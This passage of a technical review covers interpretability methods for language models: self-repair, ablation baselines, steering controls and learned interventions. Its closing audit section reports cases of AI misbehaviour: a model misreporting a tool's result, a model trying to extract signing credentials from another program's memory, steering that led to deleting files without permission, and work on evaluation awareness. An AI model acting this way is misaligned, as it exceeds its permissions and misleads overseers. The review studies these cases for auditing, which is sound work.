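Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone has restored 38% of the direct effect. If S/S′ is 1.06, the change is 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07, and the ablation appears to help. This explains why heads in the last layer can show self-repair even in models where no attention or MLP layer comes after them.

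Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. The percentages for single tokens were often extreme, so they clipped each one to between 0% and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restored the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. They present the figure as an indication that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

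The other mechanism involves erasure neurons, which are MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier component's output, so ablating that component also removes the cancellation. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the final-layer neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

However, these neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out. Adding up only the largest repairers' effects can therefore overestimate the total repair.

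### Where the repair comes from

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into parts that add up almost exactly. They used the task with John and Mary, and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name:

fall in output = lost direct contribution − release of suppression − backup response − normalisation

Released suppression is the change in the copy-suppression heads' contribution, and the backup response is the net change in the contribution of all other heads and MLPs. After ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation. An MLP that opposes the answer less also counts towards the backup response, so the response doesn't necessarily come only from components that started helping.

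The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits.

| Model | Amount restored | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The smaller model restored 110% of the loss, as in the last row of the worked example, so removing helpful heads slightly improved its answers. Much of the difference arose because the smaller model had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in small models, later layers correct an earlier overestimate of the right answer. In the four smaller models, the logit difference did rise above its final value in the middle layers and then fall, while in the two largest it was highest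 at the output.

Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but still running. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, with deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Varying the dose

Most studies of self-repair compare an intact model with an ablated one. With only these two measurements, researchers can't tell whether a later component switched on because something was missing or was always responding in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response is proportional. In their view, some later components constantly oppose an earlier signal, and ablating the signal's source just removes that opposition.

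They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a task of classifying statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They defined the margin as the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. They kept only the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model, replacing the activity of one or two MLP neurons (the core neurons) with their activity on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

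Ahmad and colleagues then adjusted the core's signal gradually. Let a be a core neuron's activity on the prompt and a′ its activity on the partner. With m as the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, they set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original activity. At λ = 0 its activity is at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the activity for the opposite answer. If the activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, these settings give 6, 4 and 2 for the true statement.

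Replacing the activity with a value v is the same as choosing λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, so any ablation can be expressed as a dose on this scale. In the example, zero ablation has a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer. A researcher who sets the neuron to zero doesn't choose this dose, and it will differ for another pair of statements.

To measure how a later direction r responds, Ahmad and colleagues put one intervention inside another:

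1. Hold the core at dose λ on the original prompt, and at the mirror-image setting, m + λΔ/2, on the partner.
2. Record the activity of r on the partner prompt in this altered model.
3. Run the original prompt with the core still at dose λ, replace r's activity with the recorded value, and measure how far the margin falls.

The fall, E(λ), is r's contribution to the verdict at that dose, and it is positive if r supports the right answer. Unlike the direct contributions in the earlier studies, it includes effects that reach the output through later layers.

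### Counterweights and relays

The results were close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term own is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ measures how much of the core's signal affects the verdict through r. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less when it weakens. One counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, its contribution rose from −1.42 in the original run to +0.47 at λ = −1.

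Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, with one slope per direction and separate values of own for true and false statements. They then measured the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5, which the fits had not used. The last column gives the share of variation at these new doses that the lines explained.

| Model | Directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | R² at new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
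| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 directions, 68 count as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A direction was included if its slope was reliably different from zero, regardless of how well the line fitted. The new doses are a better test of the line, but not a demanding one, because they lie between doses already measured, where any smooth curve should do well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the responses at the new doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still, so the true relationship bends a little. Allowing for the bend changed the slopes by a median of only 0.6% to 2.5%. Beyond λ = −1, most of the responses level off and the line no longer applies.

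The slopes are partly predictable from the model's weights. Without running the model, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's write direction aligns with the weights through which each later direction reads. Within each model, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. The same counterweights also appear in versions of the models without instruction training, which supports it further. However, the alignment has no sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicts a direction's contribution in the original run about as well as it predicts the slope.

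The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions by looking for words such as "true" and "fake" among the tokens that each direction most promotes or suppresses. Results may differ for directions without such a readable meaning, and for tasks whose answers are longer than a single verdict.

### The original backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small using a task and components that other researchers had already chosen. They varied the signal from two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, using 300 pairs of prompts with the names exchanged. Of the ten known heads in the last two layers that could respond, seven followed the law, all of them counterweights.

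| Head | Earlier label | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Five heads labeled "backup" thus respond gradually to the name movers' signal. Their slopes add up to about 0.31, roughly a third of the slope of head 10.7, the copy-suppression head. Two other backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining backup head, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives most of the signal through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers, its response became nearly linear.

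The result depends on how the lines are fitted. Without the measurement at λ = 1, two of the heads that could respond no longer pass the test, and one head in an earlier layer, which the intervention can't affect, now passes.

### Two estimates for normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues find that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the response in the directions they checked, which seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%. The difference is partly due to the type of intervention, since ablation tends to shrink the residual stream, while exchanging one natural activity for another leaves its size almost the same. At λ = −1, normalisation changed the scale of the logits by no more than 8%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their check doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component.

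The two studies also measured different things. Most of the normalisation effect in the 2024 study is the growth of existing logits. E(λ) is the difference between two runs in which the core has the same dose, so this growth cancels out, leaving only the rescaling of r's own contribution. The 4.5% is therefore not a better estimate of the quantity that Rushing and Nanda put at 30%, and it comes from only one prominent neuron in each of three models.

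The 0.14 logits in GPT-2 XL, about 14% of the repair there, may be the most useful comparison, because Gupta and colleagues deleted the heads and measured the whole response. Normalisation multiplies the existing output, so it should affect a logit difference less than a single large logit. It can't be the only cause of self-repair, because Gong and colleagues identified the backup heads in GPT-2 Small even more clearly when they held the normalisation fixed.

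### Switched on or released?

Researchers still disagree about whether the later components switch on in response to damage or follow a signal that the ablation has reduced. The table shows the contributions of three hypothetical components at different doses.

| Component | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.5 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight with own = 0, γ = −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
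| Counterweight with own = 1, γ = −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Switch that turns on at λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three gain 2 between the first column and the last, so an experiment with only those two doses can't distinguish them. The counterweight in the second row is particularly easy to mistake for a dormant backup because it contributes nothing in the original run, but it has no switch.

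Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in its activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Holding the selected heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads account for much of the repair. But the second and third components in the table would both show the same growth, so the method provides good evidence that backups exist but little evidence about whether they switch on.

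The gradual responses in GPT-2 Small and the four larger models are evidence against a sharp switch at one fixed dose. They don't exclude switches that vary by prompt, because the measurements are averages over hundreds of prompts. If a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, with those doses spread evenly between 1 and −1, its average response would be a straight line. Dose curves for single prompts would help settle this. Ahmad and colleagues say their results also can't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

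A counterweight can also support the right answer in the original run. One attention direction in Mistral has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so its fitted contribution rises from 0.219 in the original run to 0.385 at λ = −1, as one would expect of a backup. Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation that would fit such components. Each layer may correct the errors that remain in the answer held in the residual stream, so a later head does a job only to the extent that earlier heads have left it undone. In support, they note that backup name movers copy names in ordinary text. These heads also start copying in the task with John and Mary if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

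Released opposition is well established for head 10.7 and for many MLP neurons. The evidence is weaker for backup heads, whose measured slopes are small. A model could also have both kinds of response.

The difference matters for attribution because a gradient includes responses that are already active. Take the example with a direct effect of 2.0 and an offset of 60%. If the offset comes from a counterweight and everything is linear, attribution patching gives the correct total effect, 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and only a score based on direct contributions is wrong. If the offset comes from a component that switches on only after the ablation, the gradient at the original run doesn't include it, and attribution patching gives 2.0 instead of 0.8.

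Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed can miss heads that offset the effects of other heads. In GPT-2 Small, how strongly the later heads responded correlated with the weights that form their queries (rank correlation 0.82) but not with those that form their keys or values. This suggests that the name movers' signal changes where the later heads attend.

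## How the choice of intervention changes the result

A measured effect holds only for the particular change the researcher made to a component. Another change to the same component can have an effect of a different size or sign, so some disagreements between attribution scores and measured effects come from the choice of intervention rather than a flaw in the score. The earlier sections mostly treated the measured effect as the truth and the score as a prediction that could be wrong.

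### The counterfactual behind each intervention

Suppose a feature has activity 2 on a prompt, 3 on average over a reference set of prompts, and 5 on a contrasting prompt. Resample ablation, which is activation patching used to remove information, replaces the feature's activity with its value on the contrasting prompt. The table gives the change in two possible outputs, one linear in the activity a and one curved.

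| Intervention | Counterfactual | New activity | Change in y = a | Change in y = 4a − a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The feature is absent | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Mean ablation | The feature has its usual value | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample ablation | The feature has its value from another prompt | 5 | +3 | −9 |
| Steering by +2 | The feature is stronger | 4 | +2 | −4 |

Even for the linear output, zero ablation and mean ablation have effects with opposite signs, because the feature's activity on this prompt is below its average. A score of +2 correctly predicts the effect of zero ablation but has the wrong sign for mean ablation.

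Zero ablation removes everything a component adds, including any constant part that later layers rely on for every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. So if every reference prompt is in English, mean ablation can't show that a head passes information about the text's language to later layers.

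### One head, two results

In 2026 a researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that fires when text repeats. To find the attention head that makes it fire, the researcher ablated heads in the same layer on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, after which the model should predict B.

| Head | Change in the feature's activity, zero ablation | Change in the feature's activity, mean ablation |
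|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher concluded from the mean ablations that head 3 is not the feature's main source, although zero ablation alone suggests it is. The researcher's explanation for the zero-ablation result was that a head never outputs exactly zero in training, so the model may react unpredictably when one does.

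That explanation is plausible, but the mean ablation is weak evidence against head 3. The researcher averaged the head's output over the same test sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If the head sends a similar signal about the repetition each time, the average preserves it. In a linear system, replacing any component with its average over the test prompts has an average effect of exactly zero, because the increases and decreases cancel. We would therefore expect small changes in the last column whether or not head 3 drives the feature. A better test would replace the head's output with its average over sequences that contain no repetition.

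Mean ablation can still lower a feature's average activity if the feature has a threshold. Suppose a head pushes a feature's input to +4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half. The feature's activity is then 4 or 0, which averages 2. Replacing the head's output with its mean sets both the input and the activity to 0 on every prompt. In the same experiment, ablating head 6 lowered another feature, which fires on parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either method. That feature therefore probably depends on how head 6's output differs between prompts. All of these figures come from one layer of one model.

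Researchers had already seen this problem with whole heads. Li and Janson (2024) found that common ablation methods gave effects that differed by a factor of three to ten on the task with John and Mary. Miller and colleagues (2024) listed six choices that define an ablation experiment on a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to change components, edges or whole paths, which replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to change the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared had made the same choices. They concluded that a circuit's score partly reflects the experimenter's method.

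### Matching the score to the baseline

If each ablation tests a different counterfactual, an attribution score should use the same replacement value as the experiment it is meant to predict. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested how much this matters in flyvis, a neural network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 connections between cell types, few enough to test them all. Dhawan replaced the signal on each one in turn in ten trained versions of the network and measured the effect on two outputs related to the direction of motion.

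The scores came from edge attribution patching, so each score depends on the replacement signal. For zero ablation, that signal is 0. For mean ablation, it is the connection's average signal, which Dhawan calculated from other movies. For resample ablation, it is the signal from the other behaviour under study. The table compares the scores with the exact effects. "Separation" is the chance that a connection with one of the 20 largest effects has a higher score than a connection outside the top 20.

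| Score assumes | Experiment uses | Rank correlation | Separation | Top 20 identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 50% |
| Zero | Mean | 0.13 | 0.93 | 49% |
| Mean | Mean | 0.87 | 0.97 | 66% |
| Zero | Resample | 0.12 | 0.94 | 48% |
| Resample | Resample | 0.79 | 0.96 | 57% |

With the wrong baseline, the rank correlation falls almost to zero, though the scores still separate the most important connections from the rest. The hundreds of connections with tiny effects don't fully explain the drop, because among the roughly 100 with the largest effects on either output, the correlation was still only 0.13, against 0.78 for the matched scores. Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention the score was built for. Rank correlation measures only order, but a score that gets the order this wrong can't be right about the sizes either.

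Integrated Gradients also improved with a matching baseline, but only to 0.57 for one output and 0.39 for the other. Its path, like EAP-IG's, changes all 604 connections together, while the experiment changes one at a time.

### Removing the top components or keeping only them

Ablating a component tests whether the model needs it. Researchers also want to know whether a set of components is enough to produce the output. Miller and colleagues distinguish four experiments by the prompt and by which part of the model the researcher changes.

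| Prompt | Change | Result if the circuit is right | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Replace the circuit with contrasting values | Performance disappears | Necessity |
| Original | Replace everything else with contrasting values | Performance stays | Sufficiency |
| Contrasting | Replace the circuit with original values | Performance returns | Sufficiency |
| Contrasting | Replace everything else with original values | Performance stays absent | Necessity |

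A component can pass a sufficiency test and fail a necessity test, or the reverse. In the capped example min(1, a + b), either feature alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. The product a × b requires both features, so each is necessary but not sufficient. The two sufficiency tests aren't equivalent either. Restoring a circuit's values in a run on the contrasting prompt lets the restored signal spread through the rest of the model, so a circuit can pass even if it relies on components outside it.

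Even exact single-ablation effects don't give a sufficient circuit. Dhawan added connections to the fly network in order of these effects, with all other connections set to zero, until the network decoded at least six of eight movie clips much as the full network did. This took a median of 320 of the 604 connections.

The replacement value can also make a sufficiency test far too easy. When Dhawan replaced the other connections with their average signals on the same movie, a search found sets that passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the network's light receptors to its output, so the other 13 could not have been computing the answer from the input. They could still pass because the averages carried information about the movie.

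In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained rankings directly for these tests. At each training step, their method draws a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and moves the rest towards their values from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. In a variant, they changed the top k instead and trained the scores to make the model give the contrasting answer. Each ranking did better on the test that matched its training. A ranking designed to find a set worth keeping is therefore less suitable for choosing features to ablate or steer.

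Head 9.6, one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, is high in the trained ranking but among the lowest when heads are patched one at a time, perhaps because other heads make up for its loss. Arora and colleagues also found that several gradient methods that did well with contrasting values did much worse with zero ablation.

### Why ablation and amplification differ

In a linear model, if removing a feature lowers the output by 2, doubling the feature's activity raises it by 2. The curved output in the first table falls by 4 both when the feature is set to zero and when its activity doubles, because the output is highest at an intermediate level of activity.

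Thresholds can also make the effects of removing and raising a feature unequal. Suppose a feature has activity a = 2 and a later feature has activity max(0, a − 3). Setting a to 0 has no effect on the later feature, which is already inactive, but raising a to 4 increases the later feature's activity to 1. If the later feature's activity is instead capped at 2, as in min(a, 2), setting a to 0 lowers it by 2 and raising a has no effect.

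Zero ablation and steering usually also change the feature by different amounts. Zero ablation changes it by its activation on the prompt, which may be 0.1, while steering changes it by an amount the researcher chooses, which may be 20. A feature can therefore have a negligible ablation effect and a large steering effect even if the output responds linearly to the feature.

Reversing a steering direction sometimes nearly reverses its effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a direction meant to make it less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users regardless of the truth. Adding the direction changed the measured logit difference by +4.23, and adding its exact negative changed it by −3.90. But both experiments steered the model at a controlled dose, so they don't show that ablating a natural feature would mirror amplifying it.

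### Large steering doses

The residual stream has a typical size, and a large steering dose can overwhelm what the prompt put there. Suppose the residual stream h has length 10 and a researcher adds a multiple α of a unit direction perpendicular to it. The next block rescales the result to a standard length before reading it, which shrinks the original content by this factor:

share of h that remains = 10 / √(100 + α²)

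The factor is 0.98 at α = 2, 0.71 at α = 10, and 0.10 at α = 100, where later layers receive little besides the steering direction. This probably contributes to outputs like "school school school" in the steering experiments by Arad and colleagues. Such outputs show how the model behaves when most of its context is missing, and they may be weak evidence about the feature's role at ordinary activity.

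Smaller doses have side effects too. Luo and colleagues measure these by the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on neutral prompts. For a small dose c, with constants that depend on the direction,

intended effect ≈ c × constant

KL divergence ≈ c² × another constant

Doubling the dose doubles the intended effect but quadruples the disturbance to unrelated text. Two directions added at the same length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Before comparing their effects, Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each direction's dose until its KL divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11.

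Ablation and patching can produce unnatural states as well, as Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale and Nadaf's swap of the first MLP's output suggest.

### Which token positions to change

A researcher also has to decide whether to change a feature only at the last token, at selected tokens or at every token. Ablating only at the last token misses features that are active only earlier in the prompt. For example, if a feature is active only on "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in", ablating it at the last token does nothing, but ablating it at every token may remove information the model needs to answer "Rome".

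Changing a single position can also leave a second copy of the information in place. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched activations between a positive and a negative film review that differed only in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word shifted the model's verdict only about half as much as patching the whole layer, because the model could still use the unpatched word.

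Steering at every position changes the activations more in total than steering at one. It also changes the keys and values that all later tokens attend to. An attribution score and a steering effect can be compared fairly only if both cover the same positions and the score sums the contributions from all of them.

### Random features as a control

Some outputs are easy to disturb, so an intervention's effect should be compared with that of a similar but arbitrary change. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared the two in Gemma-2-2B. On prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed the features for one state, its capital and the city in the prompt, and amplified the corresponding features for another state. They then checked whether the model gave the new capital. As controls, they used sets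 with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant concepts. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended new answer.

| Subject | Pairs | Concept features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

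In three of the four subjects, however, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the concept features did. A fall in the correct answer's logit is weak evidence that an intervention hit the right features, because many kinds of damage cause it. A specific new answer is much stronger evidence. Intervening on the most influential features in the attribution graph, with the same total influence, produced the new capital in only 4.2% of cases.

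The strength of the amplification also affected the result. Birardi and Paulo first amplified features by a factor of 20, but most successes came at factors near 2.4 or 6.9. Weaker amplification often left the answer unchanged, and stronger amplification sometimes disrupted the text. They searched for the best strength and combination of features for the random sets too, so the search doesn't explain the gap.

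A control can also be too easy or too hard to beat. Luo and colleagues built their steering direction by averaging the differences between paired examples, and compared it with three kinds of control at matched KL divergence: random directions, random directions within the space spanned by the eight directions along which the activations vary most, and directions rebuilt after randomly swapping the two members of each pair. The real direction's effect was 4.23.

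| Control (320 directions each) | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Directions that beat the real one | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the main subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Pairs swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

One in twenty random directions had more than half the effect of the real one, so a positive steering effect is weak evidence without a control. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any chosen direction, so it is easy for the real direction to have a larger effect than they do. Many of the swapped controls, by contrast, still point partly along the real direction. The four that had a larger effect than the real direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they are poor evidence that an unrelated direction works equally well.

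The swapped controls made the direction fail the test of average effects that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. The direction also failed a separate test on the examples where steering worked worst. Although the measure changed by +4.23 on average, it moved the wrong way by at least 1.5 on seven of the 128 examples.

### Interventions that learn what to change

Some methods, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), train the intervention itself. DAS looks for a direction such that patching only the activations' component along it makes the model give the contrasting prompt's answer. Researchers often take a larger effect as a sign that the direction isolates a concept better. On CausalGym, a benchmark of such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation, even though patching the whole activation also replaces the component along that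 direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the two prompts' activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order,

effect of the whole = w · Δ

effect of direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The first effect exceeds 1 because the patch also moves the activations by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the prompts.

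The opposing part could in principle be a real suppressor in the model. To find out how much of the excess effect comes from training, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, across fourteen models. They worked at the last layer's output for the final token, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the prompt. With the usual objective, which rewards a larger effect, the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the prompt in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the effect of replacing the prompt typically came within 3% of it, so most of the excess comes from the objective.

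In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch to another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, but each could lead a researcher to credit a site that the model doesn't use for the task. Holding attention weights fixed removed 58% of DAS's excess effect, so much of it ran through attention.

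Learned rankings can inflate effects in a similar way. Arora and colleagues measured the share of the full model's logit difference that a set of components preserves. They averaged this share over sets of different sizes to score each ranking. Rankings trained to maximise the logit difference scored 1.67 on average across ten tasks, while rankings trained with a KL divergence scored 0.98. A score well above 1 means the selected components favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, probably in part because the ranking leaves out suppressors.

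Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, and not treating a larger learned effect as stronger evidence. Patching whole activations, which mixes two natural runs without any training, can also exaggerate an effect. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb at layer 14 moved the verdict 20% more than replacing the entire review did.

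## Consequences for safety audits

A safety audit investigates whether an AI model behaves dangerously and, if it does, why. Auditors who look inside the model can't intervene on each of its millions of features, so they use attribution scores or activity levels to choose a short list. If these measures disagree with the effects of interventions, auditors may blame the wrong feature, recommend a change that makes the model worse, or miss the feature that causes the behavior.

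AI developers now publish some of this work, often in system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability.

### OpenAI's latent attribution

Researchers at OpenAI used to look for the causes of misbehaviour by comparing a model before and after a problematic round of training. They picked the features whose activity differed most and then steered with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that these features need not cause the behaviour, and that an auditor may not have two versions of the model to compare. Their alternative uses one model and two completions of the same prompt, only one of which shows the behaviour.

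For the completion C that shows it, let L be the log-loss, which is lower when the model gives C a higher probability. Let a be the activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, d a feature's direction, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. Then

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This is attribution patching for mean ablation. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the activations had their average value along d, so a positive score means that the feature supports C. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the other completion, C′, and average the result over many pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so only the gradients differ. With g′ as the gradient for C′,

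difference in scores = ((g′ − g) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The difference is therefore an attribution for the log-probability of C minus that of C′. As with a logit difference, a feature that raises both log-probabilities by the same amount scores zero.

The researchers first tested a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had started to misbehave in other areas. They used 35 pairs of completions to choose the 100 features with the largest differences, typically from an SAE with two million features. They then suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, amplified it in a well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the results. A second test used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

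In both tests, selecting features by attribution found more that changed the behaviour than selecting 100 by difference in activity, and the average change was larger. The same feature ranked first in both tests and had the strongest steering effect towards both behaviours, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

That is good evidence that the ranking finds features with large effects, but weaker evidence about what caused the original misbehaviour. The top feature is most active on political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text. A grader would probably count such text as misaligned even if the feature had little to do with inaccurate health advice. The features were also amplified in a different model from the one the scores describe. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't state how many of the 100 features had no effect or a reversed one,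 which an auditor would want to know. They warn that the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between a and ā. Their formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so a feature can get a high score on a prompt where it is inactive in the SAE.

### Attribution graphs in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that Claude was misleading the user on purpose. An attribution graph suggested instead that Claude had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and that an "ends in 91" feature from that point outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

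The timing supports this explanation. In Anthropic's example, the deception features were active on tokens after the wrong report, so that activity couldn't have caused it. But the graph is better evidence of where the answer came from than of why Claude attended to its own earlier work instead of the tool's result. A feature related to deception could have directed attention there, and a graph that holds attention fixed wouldn't show this. Anthropic reports no intervention on either mechanism. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether Claude then reports 492 would be a simple test of the graph's main result.

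The same system card uses a graph to explain what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. During training, Claude repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. The graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Claude read the problem. This fits what Anthropic already knew, that the training data had wrongly rewarded the answer 48.

### Features that fail to control behaviour

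Steering experiments in system cards show that a feature can have the opposite effect to the one its alarming label suggests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a session in which a user asked the model to submit a signed software change without giving it the signing credentials. The model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while it did this.

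Amplifying and suppressing this feature both made the search less likely. Amplification led the model to call the task unsafe and refuse more often, while suppression led it to pursue the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and disapproval of it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, which fits this interpretation, but the similarity is weak (the top three have a cosine similarity of 0.13).

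If both raising and lowering a feature's activity make a behaviour rarer, the behaviour is most common near the feature's ordinary level. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so a gradient-based score there would be close to zero even though both interventions have large effects.

The labels on emotion directions were also a poor guide to the effects of steering with them. Steering Mythos Preview with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Directions for negative emotions had the opposite effect. But observation and intervention agreed in this case, because the positive directions were also more active before destructive actions in ordinary transcripts.

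Changes in activity during training were less informative, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that differences in activity are a weaker guide than attribution. Anthropic had difficulty finding a clear correlation between how much a feature's activity had shifted and how much steering with it affected misbehaviour. The effects of individual features also often changed during training.

Results on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, include several null effects. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed four directions related to this awareness and compared them with random directions. The four directions were averages of differences between prompts, not features chosen by attribution.

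| Test | Effect of suppressing the directions |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audits | One direction moderately increased misbehaviour, and the others had much smaller effects |
| Sabotage, framing someone for a crime, and blackmail | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |
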